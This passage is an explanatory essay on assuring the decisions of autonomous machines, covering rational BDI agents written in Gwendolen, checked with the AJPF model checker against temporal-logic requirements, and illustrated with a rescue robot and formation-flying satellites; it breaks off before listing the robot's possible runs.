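# Assuring the decisions of autonomous systems with rational agents and model checking

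## Why is testing not enough to assure an autonomous machine's decisions?

An autonomous system is a machine that decides what to do, and when, without direct human control. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and inspection robots can all do this to some degree. Dennis and Fisher's textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the usual reasons for building such machines. Signals take too long to reach a planetary rover for anyone to steer it from Earth. Nuclear and chemical hazards keep people away from places that need inspecting. A controller on the ground may be able to manage one drone within line of sight, but can't manage two hundred at once.

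Software in autonomous machines makes decisions that a driver, pilot or operator used to make, and somebody has to show that those decisions will be acceptable before the machine goes to work. One method puts the high-level decisions in a separate program, called a rational agent, which chooses actions from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Engineers then apply model checking, in which a tool explores every decision the program can make under stated inputs and checks each against a requirement written in logic. This method covers only part of the problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of an international workshop, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, because nobody can fully predict what sophisticated reasoning will do in a complicated environment.

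### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous machines

Many machines run unattended without being autonomous in this sense. An automatic machine follows a script, like a legged robot that repeats the same stride on every surface. An adaptive machine adjusts to its surroundings, usually through a continuous feedback loop. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand, taking shorter, slower steps on ice and lifting its legs higher on sand. They would not call this decision-making. The robot becomes autonomous only if it can also leave the line, for instance to examine an object of interest.

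The autonomous robot differs in that its choice depends on its own goals and picture of the situation as well as on the ground beneath it. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues offer a rough test for telling adaptive and autonomous systems apart. An adaptive system that meets the same situation repeatedly will respond the same way each time, perhaps more efficiently, whereas an autonomous system could respond differently on the tenth occasion, for example because it has concluded that its sensors are unreliable. The boundary is not sharp, and an outside observer often cannot tell which kind a machine is.

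People and machines also share decisions. Aerospace engineers often use a scale called PACT, which runs from level 0, where a human makes all the decisions, to level 5, where the system chooses and acts by itself. The differences between levels can be small. At level 4a the system acts only if a human approves, and at 4b it acts unless a human objects. The upper levels are the hardest to assure, because there may be no human able to correct a bad choice quickly.

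An aircraft's autopilot can hold a path, keep the aircraft level and steer around obstacles, but the pilot decides where to go, when to change the route and what to do in an emergency. *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides by Fisher and Dennis, describes a scheme in which a rational agent replaces the pilot and the autopilot keeps its role.

### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

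Verification checks a system against its requirements, while validation checks that it does what people need it to do in its real surroundings. A machine can pass verification and still fail validation if a requirement is wrong. For example, if the specification demands left turns near an airfield where all the other traffic turns right, flawless software will turn left and put the aircraft in danger.

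Engineers can verify a system by testing or simulation. Formal verification goes further by requiring them to write the requirement in logic and prove mathematically that the system, or a description of it, satisfies that requirement.

Assurance is the broader task of giving people justified confidence in a machine. It usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification is a decision by a regulator or another authorised body that the system meets the requirements for use. Fisher, Collins and colleagues stress that this is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. A certificate means that the law can treat the machine as "safe enough" and the risk of deploying it as acceptable, but it does not guarantee safety.

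### Where lists of hazards run out

In conventional assurance, engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and severe each hazard is, and design a response. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, identify three assumptions behind this practice: there are finitely many hazards, engineers can identify them all beforehand, and the set does not change over the system's life.

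The assumptions may well hold in a predictable environment. Engineers can then list the decisions the machine will face and code the answers in advance, as Fisher (2021) noted in a talk also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. According to Farrell and colleagues, the clearest successes in autonomy so far are robots in closed factories and warehouses, where the operators control the surroundings.

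A home robot with caring duties violates all three assumptions. Nobody can list every situation it will meet, and if part of it learns during use, it may acquire behaviour that did not exist when the engineers made their list. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues warn that keeping these assumptions would limit autonomous systems to the most static environments.

Removing the pilot makes matters worse, because safety arguments for crewed aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information and capabilities will act to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely specify more than that (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*). Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues give examples of what this assumption leaves unstated. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and would notice if a wing came off even though no requirement obliges anyone to keep checking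 for it. In one incident, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Software will do none of this unless somebody specifies it, so the engineers who replace the pilot must first specify duties that nobody previously needed to write down.

### What each method of checking covers

If engineers cannot list the situations in advance, they might hope to test the machine in enough of them. The table compares testing with three other approaches.

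| Method | What engineers examine | What a favourable result covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The running software or the whole machine | The runs that somebody tried | Cannot show that a bad run is impossible |
| Simulation | The software in a modelled world | More runs, including dangerous ones | Still a sample, and only as good as the modelled world |
| Deductive proof | A logical description of the system | Every run that fits the description, even if there are infinitely many states | Needs expert effort; a failed proof may not reveal the fault |
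| Model checking | A finite model, or the program's own code | Every run under the stated inputs | The number of states can outgrow the computer |

Testing an autonomous aircraft for long enough to show that catastrophic failures are acceptably rare is impractical. Fisher, Collins and colleagues cite a typical aviation target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ such failures per flight hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, engineers need a T for which this chance is at most 0.05 when λ equals 10⁻⁹. This takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the software, in conditions like those of the test flights. Farrell and colleagues list "how many tests are enough" among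 the field's open questions.

Simulation allows more hours of testing at less risk, but the modelled world differs from the real one. In one case study, Farrell and colleagues describe a spacecraft that must grasp a piece of space debris with a robotic arm. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits.

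Deductive proof and model checking both aim to cover every run of a system. In a deductive proof, the engineer describes the system by a logical formula ψ and shows that ψ implies the required property φ. In model checking, a tool automatically checks whether φ holds on every execution of a model M. A proof needs a specialist to guide it and to work out what went wrong if it fails. A model checker needs no guidance once it has the model and the property, and if the property fails, it returns an execution that violates it.

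A decision-making program with ten yes-or-no inputs can receive 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations at each step. Over five steps there are 2⁵⁰ possible input sequences, more than a thousand trillion, which is too many for any test campaign to run. Exhaustive search is still possible because many sequences leave the program in the same state. A model checker records the states it has visited and does not explore the same one twice, so a finite number of states can account for runs of any length.

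Even with these savings, exploring every reachable state can take too much computation. *AS2FM* (2025), a work on checking robot software, gives this as the reason for the lack of tools that can efficiently check a complex robot as a whole. Model checking can also give misleading results if the model leaves out a behaviour of the real system or the requirement misstates what people want. Program model checking removes the first of these risks by checking the program's actual execution paths instead of a separate abstract model, but it is usually much slower. *Safe-ROS* (2025), a design for robots in safety-critical work, also distinguishes between the two methods.

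### "Always", "eventually" and a single failing run

Model checkers need requirements in a precise language, usually temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two main operators are □, meaning "always", and ◇, meaning "eventually". An execution is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The formula □p holds on an execution if p is true in every state, and ◇p holds if p is true in at least one. A system satisfies a requirement when all its possible executions do.

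Take the rule that an aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission. In temporal logic it fits on one line:

□(taxiing ⇒ clearance)

This means that at every moment, if the aircraft is taxiing, it has clearance. Suppose a programming mistake makes the software start taxiing as soon as it has requested clearance, without waiting for the answer. In one execution, the aircraft is parked without clearance in s₀, sends the request in s₁ while still parked, and is taxiing in s₂ before any clearance has arrived. The formula inside the brackets is false in s₂, so the □ formula is false for this execution, and the system fails the requirement even if a million other runs were faultless. Logicians call such an execution a counterexample. The programmer can follow it step by step from the start to find the mistake.

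An aircraft that never moves satisfies the taxi rule perfectly. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues make the same point about an automated air traffic controller, which could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every flight. Requirements that something bad never happens (safety properties) therefore need companions saying that something good does eventually happen (liveness properties), for instance:

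□(clearance ⇒ ◇taxiing)

Ordinary testing cannot refute the requirement that whenever an aircraft has clearance, it eventually taxies. However long a tester watches a stationary aircraft, it might still move a minute later. A model checker can refute the requirement, because in a finite model an endless wait appears as a loop in which the system returns to an earlier state without the aircraft having taxied, and can repeat this forever.

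### Checking the choices and the reasons for them

Model checking can't explore every state of an entire aircraft in real weather, because positions, speeds and winds vary continuously. In 2013, Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed a way around this problem, based on a layered design already common in robotics and aerospace. The bottom layer is the hardware. The middle layer is a control system, such as an autopilot, which handles continuous movement. The top layer is a rational agent, which makes the high-level choices. Once the agent has picked a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the agent steps in again only when there is a new decision to make or something goes wrong.

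Engineers then analyse each layer with a method that suits it. They test the hardware in real environments, study the control system mathematically and in simulation using good, long-established techniques, and apply formal verification to the agent. Formal verification is feasible because the agent seldom works with exact sensor values. It receives alerts about conditions such as whether a threshold has been reached, and moves among a limited number of distinct situations.

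The older alternative was to combine decisions and control in a hybrid automaton, a mathematical machine that jumps between discrete states while continuous quantities change within each state. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that such models scale poorly as the decisions grow more complicated. The models also make it difficult to explain at a high level why the system acted as it did.

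The 2013 proposal relies heavily on that last point. Engineers care about what ordinary software does and when, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that with autonomous software it is often vital to know why as well. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues illustrate this with two speeding cars. One has a wrong belief about the speed limit, and the other believes that speeding briefly is the best way to avoid an accident. A speed camera would record the same offence for both, but the first car needs better information, while the second raises a question about which rules its designers allow it to break.

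A rational agent makes this kind of question answerable because its reasons are part of the program. "Belief" here is a technical term for an item of information that the program holds, which may be incomplete or wrong. Writing B for "the agent believes", Fisher, Dennis and Webster stated the taxi rule as

□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

A model checker can examine the agent's information and choices without a model of the airport. It gives the agent every combination of incoming information and searches for a case in which the agent believes it is taxiing but does not believe it has clearance. To draw conclusions about the aircraft itself, engineers add their assumptions about sensors and controls as separate logical statements, which others can see and challenge.

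Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the narrower target on two grounds. First, no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. Second, we judge people in much the same way, by whether they made the safest choice they could with the information they had. An agent is easier to assess than a pilot in one respect, because a certifier can inspect the agent's intentions but has to assume that the pilot's are good. The resulting guarantee is weaker, however. Fisher and Dennis say in their slides that they can prove that a robot never intends harm and always tries to be safe, but can never prove that it is safe.

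The proposal works only if the important decisions are made by an explicit program. Farrell and colleagues describe this choice as a compromise, because symbolic programs of this sort are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine learning typically scales better. The method has become fairly mature. The 2023 book by Dennis and Fisher develops it with a dedicated agent language, Gwendolen, and a model checker, AJPF, and applies it to satellites, unmanned aircraft and ethical choices. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives verification as one benefit of having a rational agent make a robot's executive decisions. AJPF checks the same agent code that will run on the robot, but does so offline, so it does not slow the robot down.

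## How does a rational agent decide what to do?

The agents that AJPF checks follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. It began as a philosophical account of how people make decisions, and programmers later turned it into a way of writing software.

### From human intentions to agent programs

The philosopher Michael Bratman set out the account in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Desires and intentions both move people to act, but an intention also involves commitment. Someone can want both to go to the cinema and to stay at home on the same evening. Once she intends to go to the cinema, she stops weighing the two unless something changes, and turns to smaller questions such as which bus to catch. Her plan starts out partial, and she fills in the details as she goes.

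Commitment is useful for machines too, because a machine that reconsidered all its options at every moment would have little time left to act. In 1987 Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky presented the Procedural Reasoning System, which *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) treats as the ancestor of the many later BDI programming languages. An early application diagnosed faults in the space shuttle's manoeuvring thrusters, using over 1,000 facts about the thruster system and more than 100 procedures, many written by shuttle mission controllers.

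Meanwhile, Anand Rao and Georgeff were developing logics of belief, desire and intention. In the standard version, which Fisher and Dennis summarise in their slides, an agent that believes p does not also believe its opposite:

B p ⇒ ¬B ¬p

The logic has no rule B p ⇒ p, so a belief can be false. Beliefs, intentions and desires must each be consistent, which rules out conflicting desires like those of the would-be cinema-goer.

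Rao and Georgeff (1995) complained in *BDI Agents* that the theory and the working systems had developed with little or no connection, and tried to join them. A year later Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small language meant to make the connection easier to study. Gwendolen belongs to the same family. Dennis and Farwer explain in *Gwendolen* that they developed it to test a toolkit for building agent languages and the toolkit's link to a model checker, so verification was part of the language's purpose from the start.

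### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

An agent can hold beliefs about itself, its surroundings or other agents. It stores them in a belief base and can use rules to derive more from them. If a fact is not in the belief base and cannot be derived from it, the agent does not believe that fact, which is weaker than believing it to be false. A robot that has never looked in a room does not believe that the room is occupied, but it may not believe that the room is empty either.

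A goal is a state of affairs the agent is to bring about. Agent languages generally use the term "goal" where the theory uses "desire". Gwendolen has two kinds of goal. An achieve goal lasts until the agent believes the desired state holds, so the agent may try several plans for it in turn. A perform goal disappears once a plan for it has run, whether or not the plan worked.

A plan is a rule that specifies what the agent should do when a certain event occurs and a certain condition holds. Programmers normally write the plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them rather than inventing new ones.

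Definitions of intention vary. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey, defines intentions as commitments to achieving particular goals. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) treats them as partly executed plans, stored in an "intention base". *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) also treats them as plans, writing I[t] ⊂ Π, where I[t] is the set of intentions in reasoning round t and Π is the set of all the agent's plans.

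Gwendolen records a goal and its plan together in an intention, which *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) defines as a stack of rows. Each row holds one step to carry out (a "deed"), the event that led to it, and the values of any variables. In the paper's example, a robot with the goal of cleaning starts with two deeds, going to room 1 and vacuuming it. When it reaches the first deed, it selects a plan for getting to a room and puts three new deeds on top of the stack, which are to work out a route, follow it and enter. The robot doesn't decide how to vacuum until it arrives, so its intention is a software version of Bratman's partial plan.

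Dennis and colleagues count an agent as intending f, rather than only desiring it, if f is among its goals and it has selected a plan that can achieve f. An agent that has the goal of reaching the roof, but no plan that fits the situation, desires to reach the roof but does not intend to.

### The reasoning cycle

Every agent language comes with an interpreter, the program that runs the agent. The interpreter repeats a fixed sequence called the reasoning cycle. Dennis divides Gwendolen's cycle into six stages, beginning with the choice of an intention. Since the cycle is a loop, the description can equally well start with perception:

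1. **Perceive.** The agent collects its current percepts and any messages. It prepares to add a belief for each new percept, and to remove any belief that came from a percept which has since disappeared.
2. **Choose an intention.** By default the interpreter takes the newest one that is not waiting for something. Adding a belief from a new percept counts as an intention of its own, so the belief base changes when the interpreter gets to it.
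3. **Find the plans that apply.** If the intention already has a next deed, the agent carries on with it. Otherwise the agent looks for plans whose trigger matches the latest event and whose guard holds.
4. **Select one plan.** The default is the first applicable plan in the programmer's list, so the order of the list can change what the agent does. The steps of the plan go on top of the intention.
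5. **Execute one deed.** The agent might add a belief, adopt a goal or send a command to the motors. Then the cycle starts again.

The agent carries out only one deed per cycle, so new information can arrive halfway through a plan. To run several deeds without other reasoning in between, a programmer can lock the intention, which makes the interpreter stay with it until a later deed unlocks it.

If no plan applies to a new goal, the agent marks the goal as a problem and carries on, in case a plan becomes applicable later. If no plan applies to a new belief, the agent ignores it, since most changes of belief call for no response. When every intention is waiting, the agent sleeps until something new arrives.

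### The search-and-rescue robot

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the language with a robot that searches collapsed buildings. The robot moves around a grid looking for a buried person, and its sensors detect the person only when both are in the same square. It starts with one goal, which is to reach a state in which it can leave. It achieves this by finding the person or concluding that the area is empty.

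Every Gwendolen plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, the guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and the body is a list of deeds. +b adds the belief b, −b removes it, and +!g adopts the goal g. B means "believes" and ~ means "not". Capital letters are variables, which the interpreter fills in from the agent's beliefs. The version below simplifies the program slightly by giving each square one number instead of two coordinates.

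```
Belief rules
B area_empty :- ~(B square(X) & ~B empty(X))
B unchecked(X) :- B square(X) & ~B at(X) & ~B empty(X)

Initial goal
leave [achieve]

Plans
P1  +!leave : {~B at(Y), B unchecked(X)}
       ← +at(X), move_to(X)
P2  +!leave : {B at(X), ~B human, ~B area_empty, B unchecked(Y)}
       ← +empty(X), -at(X), +at(Y), move_to(Y)
P3  +!leave : {B at(X), ~B human, ~B area_empty, ~B unchecked(Y)}
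       ← +empty(X), -at(X)
P4  +!leave : {B at(X), B human}
       ← +found
P5  +!leave : {B area_empty}
       ← +leave
P6  +found : {B at(X)}
       ← send(lifter, human(X)), +sent(lifter, human(X)), +leave
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The first rule means that the agent believes the area is empty if it believes every square is empty. The second means that a square is unchecked if the robot is not in it and has not recorded it as empty. P2 applies when the robot is in square X, does not believe it can see a human, and still has an unchecked square Y. The robot then records X as empty and moves to Y. The lifter in P6 is a second robot, which removes rubble.

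Suppose the grid has only squares 1 and 2, and the person is in square 2. The agent believes square(1) and square(2) throughout, so the table leaves them out. Each row covers several reasoning cycles, because the interpreter carries out one deed at a time.

| Step | What happens | Other beliefs afterwards | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program starts | None | leave |
| 1 | P1 applies with X = 1; the robot moves to square 1 | at(1) | leave |
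| 2 | The sensors report no human; P2 applies with X = 1 and Y = 2; the robot moves to square 2 | empty(1), at(2) | leave |
| 3 | The sensors report a human | empty(1), at(2), human | leave |
| 4 | P4 applies | empty(1), at(2), human, found | leave |
| 5 | The new belief "found" triggers P6; the robot messages the lifter | empty(1), at(2), human, found, sent(lifter, human(2)), leave | leave |
| 6 | The interpreter returns to the goal and finds that the agent already believes it | As in step 5 | None |

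At step 1, only P1 can apply. P2, P3 and P4 apply only if the robot believes it is in some square, and P5 only if it believes the area is empty. The goal remains after each of the first five steps because it is an achieve goal. Whenever a plan ends and the agent still does not believe "leave", it selects another plan.

If square 2 had been empty as well, P3 would have applied at step 3. The robot would have recorded square 2 as empty, the first belief rule would have given area_empty, and P5 would have added "leave". Following two runs by hand doesn't show what happens in the other runs, so Dennis and colleagues then checked the program with AJPF.

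P1 and P2 add the belief about the robot's new position before they send the command to move. The program therefore sets the belief at(2) without confirming that the robot has moved, and the belief will be wrong if the wheels slip.

The timing of step 3 matters too. By default, the interpreter deals with the newest intention first, so it stores the belief "human" before it returns to the goal. Gwendolen lets a programmer replace this rule. If the new rule always put the older goal first, the agent would select its next plan before processing the percept. P3 would apply, and the robot would record square 2 as empty with the person still in it. Dennis notes that one variant of Gwendolen puts percepts straight into the belief base, which prevents this error.

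### From sensor readings to beliefs

The rescue program uses the belief "human" but does not define how a sensor signal becomes that belief. In a real machine, another component has to do the conversion. The layered design in the previous section put a rational agent on top of a control system. For a group of satellites flying in formation, Dennis and colleagues added a component between these layers, which they call the abstraction engine.

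The design has four parts. The reasoning engine is the rational agent. The physical engine contains the feedback controllers, which read the sensors and drive the thrusters. The continuous engine does calculations on request, such as working out a path to a new position. The abstraction engine connects the other two to the agent. It turns numbers into beliefs for the agent, and the agent's decisions into detailed commands for the other engines.

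Take one thruster, called x, which can draw on either of two fuel lines. The physical engine reports the pressure in both incoming lines, the pressure P in the outgoing line, the current and the voltage. Dennis and colleagues programmed the abstraction engine with a threshold:

- If P < 1, add the belief broken(x).
- If P > 1 and the agent believes broken(x), remove that belief.

When the reading is 65.3, the agent does not believe that anything is wrong. If the line then ruptures and the next reading is 0.8, the abstraction engine adds broken(x). The reasoning engine receives only this fact from the five numbers.

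The new belief triggers a plan in the reasoning engine. The plan's guard checks whether the thruster is repairable, which is true under a belief rule if the thruster is still using its first fuel line. If so, the agent requests a switch to the second line. The abstraction engine translates the request into settings for three valves, records that the thruster is on its second line, waits, and removes the belief broken(x).

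If the next reading is still below 1, the abstraction engine adds the belief again. The thruster has no third line, so the agent abandons the manoeuvre. It drops its goal of holding its place in the formation, informs the group's lead satellite and switches off the thrusters.

A single belief can represent much more than a pressure reading. In a cruise-control example by the same team, the agent receives a belief called "safe", which is based on an inequality involving the positions and speeds of two cars, their braking and acceleration limits and their reaction time. The agent uses only the yes-or-no answer.

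Dennis and colleagues tested the satellite design in simulation and on laboratory hardware. In simulation, a program they called a "gremlin" inserted hardware failures at chosen moments. In the laboratory, they physically moved the satellites off course.

### Why not use a single hybrid automaton?

The older approach would describe the whole satellite with one hybrid automaton. Each state has a condition that must hold while the system is in it. When the condition fails, the automaton jumps to another state, and further rules set the starting values of quantities such as position and pressure. For example, if the pressure drops below 1, the automaton could jump from "flying on line 1" to "flying on line 2".

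This is a natural way to describe one thruster, but the number of states grows quickly. Three thrusters, each on its first line, on its second or out of action, give 27 combinations. The satellite can also receive any of eight position instructions, so there are 216 combinations, not counting messages or abandoned manoeuvres. In an agent program, a single plan with a variable covers a break in any of the three thrusters, wherever the satellite is heading. Dennis and colleagues say that engineers can concentrate on the factors relevant to a decision instead of describing every configuration.

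They also argue that mixing decisions with control equations makes the code harder to understand and reuse, and so more prone to errors. Checking is harder too. To find out what can happen in the state "flying on line 2", a tool needs the possible positions and speeds on entering it, which depend on the earlier states. So engineers generally can't analyse one part of the automaton separately and keep the result when another part changes.

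The most widely used tools work only on linear hybrid automata, whose conditions are lists of linear inequalities that must all hold. A logical inference that an agent makes in one step may therefore need a series of states. To avoid this, modellers often replace the decision process with a free choice among its possible outcomes. This makes the model manageable, but the tool may report dangerous behaviour that the real decision program would have ruled out.

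A hybrid automaton describes the physical world as well as the software, so it is rarely the program that runs on the machine. Engineers who check it are checking a model of that program.

These arguments come from people who were developing an alternative to the single automaton, which does have one advantage. It lets a tool follow a decision through to its physical effects, which a model of the agent alone leaves out. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their approach a complement to the older one. Their approach examines decisions closely and simplifies the physics, while hybrid automata usually do the reverse.

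The drawback of this separation is that the agent's decisions depend on the abstraction being right. The agent cannot distinguish a reading of 0.99 from one of 0.01, since both produce the same belief. If the pressure sensor sticks at 65.3 while fuel leaks out, the belief broken(x) never appears, and the agent will keep using the ruptured line even if its reasoning engine is faultless. Checking the agent's plans would not reveal a badly chosen threshold.

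Dennis and colleagues admit that good abstractions are hard to find. A coarse one may be far from the real system, while a detailed one can be too complicated to analyse. They chose a coarse one and wrote it as a separate program, so other engineers can inspect its thresholds and list every belief it can add. From that list, the engineers can work out which inputs the model checker has to try.

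## How does a model checker examine every decision of an agent program?

Every Gwendolen program runs inside an interpreter written in Java, so a tool that can explore everything the interpreter might do with an agent program can explore everything the agent might decide. AJPF is such a tool. It adds agent concepts to Java PathFinder (JPF), NASA's model checker for ordinary Java programs.

### A virtual machine that can go back

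A compiler turns a Java program into simple instructions, which another program, the virtual machine, carries out. An ordinary virtual machine only runs forwards. If the program generates a random number, or if two parts of it are ready to run at once, the machine takes one option and keeps no record of the others.

JPF has its own virtual machine, which records every such choice. When a run ends or reaches a state that JPF has already visited, JPF returns to the latest choice with an untried option, restores the program's state at that point and takes that option. The search ends when no untried options remain.

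*The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) includes the log of a search over two small agents, one holding a block and the other a flag. The model checker JPF numbers the states as it finds them. It runs forward through states 0 to 5, tries both options at state 5, and reaches states 6 and 7. It then goes back to state 4, takes the other option there and finds state 8. The next step leads to state 6, which JPF has already visited, so it turns back. The whole search found 31 states in five seconds.

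While the virtual machine runs the program, another component, the listener, compares each state with the requirement. To save work, JPF can group unimportant operations into one step, so the listener moves only when something relevant has changed.

JPF is still slow because its virtual machine is a Java program that runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine. To check an agent, the computer has to run the agent's program on an interpreter, the interpreter on JPF, and JPF on the ordinary virtual machine.

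### Adding agents to JPF

JPF has no built-in representation of beliefs or goals. Researchers who wanted to check programs in AgentSpeak, the language family that includes Gwendolen, at first had to encode the agent's states by hand in the input language of an existing model checker. Every new agent language would have required the same work. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built MCAPL, a framework with two parts, to avoid this, and describe it in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011).

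The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a set of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, which programmers use to build an interpreter for an agent language. The model checker, AJPF, looks up the agent's beliefs and goals in the same classes, so it can check programs in many languages, and even a system whose agents use different ones. The MCAPL distribution includes the agent language Gwendolen, along with a variant of Gwendolen for space systems and a version of another agent language, GOAL.

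The interpreter notifies AJPF when it reaches a state worth checking, and the interpreter's designer decides where those states occur. By default, AJPF adds a state each time the agent advances through its reasoning cycle. Engineers can switch this off so that AJPF adds states only where the program branches. The search then has fewer states, but Dennis warns that it can miss states of interest. For example, if an agent forms an intention and carries it out between two checks, AJPF will not detect the intention.

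If there are several agents, the order in which they run also matters. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) applies AJPF to agents that take account of an organisation's rules. It explains that at each step in AJPF a controller checks which agents are awake, and the search then branches on which of them runs next.

### Writing requirements about an agent

AJPF's property language adds the following operators to temporal logic, where ag is an agent's name and f is a simple statement such as at(2).

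| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B_ag f | f follows from the agent's beliefs and belief rules |
| G_ag f | f is among the agent's goals |
| I_ag f | f is among the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| ID_ag f | The agent intends to take the action f |
| A_ag f | The last action that changed the environment was f, and ag took it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

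The environment in the last two rows is the program that stands in for the outside world during checking. P(human) therefore means that this program is currently supplying the percept "human", and B human means that the agent has added it to its beliefs.

Engineers combine these statements using "and", "or", "not", "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). In the syntax of the tool, Fisher and Dennis write the main requirement for the rescue robot like this:

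```
[] (B(searcher, leave)
    -> (B(searcher, found) || B(searcher, area_empty)))
```

The operators □ and ◇ are defined using two more basic operators, "until" (U) and "release" (R). The formula φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds, and that φ holds at every moment before then. The formula φ R ψ means that ψ must hold up to and including the first moment when φ holds, or for ever if φ never holds. For example, "clearance R parked" requires an aircraft to stay parked until it has clearance, or for ever if clearance never comes. "Eventually ψ" is short for "true U ψ", and "always ψ" for "false R ψ".

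The 2016 paper by Dennis and colleagues prints a different definition of release from this standard one, and the 2024 manual repeats it. In both, φ R ψ holds if φ is true in every state, or if φ is true up to some state in which both φ and ψ are true. This appears to swap the two formulas, since ψ is normally the one that has to keep holding. Taken literally, the printed definition would make "false R ψ" impossible to satisfy, so no "always" requirement could hold. The tool seems to follow the standard definition. In the manual's example of a failed check, the log contains a formula of the form "false R ψ", which Dennis explains as "always ψ".

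### Searching for a violation

AJPF checks a requirement by looking for a run that breaks it. Fisher and Dennis explain the method with a tiny program that sets x to 1, 2, 3 or 4 at random, then moves x one step at a time towards 2 and stops when x reaches 2. The requirement is ◇(x = 2).

The checker first negates the requirement. A run breaks ◇(x = 2) if x never becomes 2, which is □(x ≠ 2).

Next, the checker turns the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite sequences. The machine has states, some of them marked "accepting", and arrows between them that each carry a condition. It accepts a sequence if it can follow the arrows for ever and pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For □(x ≠ 2), the machine needs only one state, which is accepting and has an arrow back to itself with the condition x ≠ 2. If x is ever 2, the machine has no arrow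 to follow and rejects the sequence.

The checker then runs the program and the automaton side by side as a combined system called the product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the program and q is a state of the automaton. The product can go from (s, q) to (s′, q′) if the program can go from s to s′ and the automaton has an arrow from q to q′ whose condition is true in s′.

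An accepting run of the product is a run of the program that breaks the requirement. Because the product has finitely many states, an infinite run must repeat at least one of them. The checker therefore looks for a loop that is reachable from the start and contains an accepting state. A run that stops can count as repeating its last state for ever.

In the example, the possible runs are 1→2, 2, 3→2 and 4→3→2. The automaton gets stuck in all four when x becomes 2, so there is no accepting run and the requirement holds.

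Building the entire product in advance could take a lot of memory, so AJPF builds it during the search, advancing the program and the automaton together. It can stop at the first violation, and it can abandon a branch once nothing later on that branch could break the requirement. For example, "eventually x = 2" cannot be broken once x is 2.

In the example with the block and the flag, Dennis also asks AJPF to prove the false claim that the agent with the flag eventually believes it is holding the block. AJPF reports an accepting run through program states 0 to 6. The programmer can see from the log that this agent puts down its flag, takes another action and goes to sleep. The other agent puts down the block, which wakes the first agent, but the first agent goes back to sleep without picking up the block. AJPF can also save the list of choices that led to the failure, so the programmer can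 replay the run in the ordinary interpreter.

### Supplying the percepts

An agent running alone receives no information from outside, so the rescue robot would never believe it could see a human, and the search would never reach the plans for that case. Engineers therefore write a verification environment, a Java program that supplies the agent with percepts and responds to its actions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) points out that JPF can then explore the agent and the environment together.

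The verification environment chooses percepts with a random-number call. An ordinary virtual machine would return one value from this call, but JPF creates a branch for every possible value, so the search covers both "human" and "no human". JPF ignores how likely each value is, so even a one-in-a-million percept gets a branch.

Someone must also decide when the percepts can change. For their satellites, Dennis and colleagues drew a new set of percepts each time the agent acted, assuming that only actions take time. An action has its expected result in some of the branches that follow it but not in others. Changing the percepts only when the agent acts leaves out information that arrives while it is still reasoning.

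The abstraction engine, which turns sensor readings into beliefs, made it easier to identify which percepts to include. The team read its code and listed every belief it could add. These beliefs concerned the satellite's position, broken thrusters, the fuel line in use and the plans available for moving. Another component could generate any number of names for these plans, but the agent passed names on without examining them, so a single placeholder was enough. The team made the list by hand and suggested automating this step so that nobody overlooks an input.

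An environment like this also produces combinations that should never occur, such as reports in the cruise-control example that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. If a requirement holds even then, it has been shown to hold in more cases than necessary. If it fails only in such cases, the failure may be a false alarm, although the team note that a faulty sensor could send contradictory reports. Engineers can rule out a combination by adding an assumption to the requirement.

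### Checking the rescue robot

The rescue robot's main requirement is that if it believes it can leave, it must believe either that it has found the human or that the area is empty:

□(B leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

A run breaks this requirement only if it reaches a program state in which the robot believes "leave" but neither "found" nor "area_empty". The automaton for the negated requirement has two states. It starts in "waiting" and can move to "violated", the accepting state, only when the program reaches such a program state.

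Take the version of the program from the previous section, with two squares and plans P1 to P6. Suppose that "human" is the only percept, that the environment chooses it afresh after each move, and that the robot goes to square 1 first. There are three possible runs:

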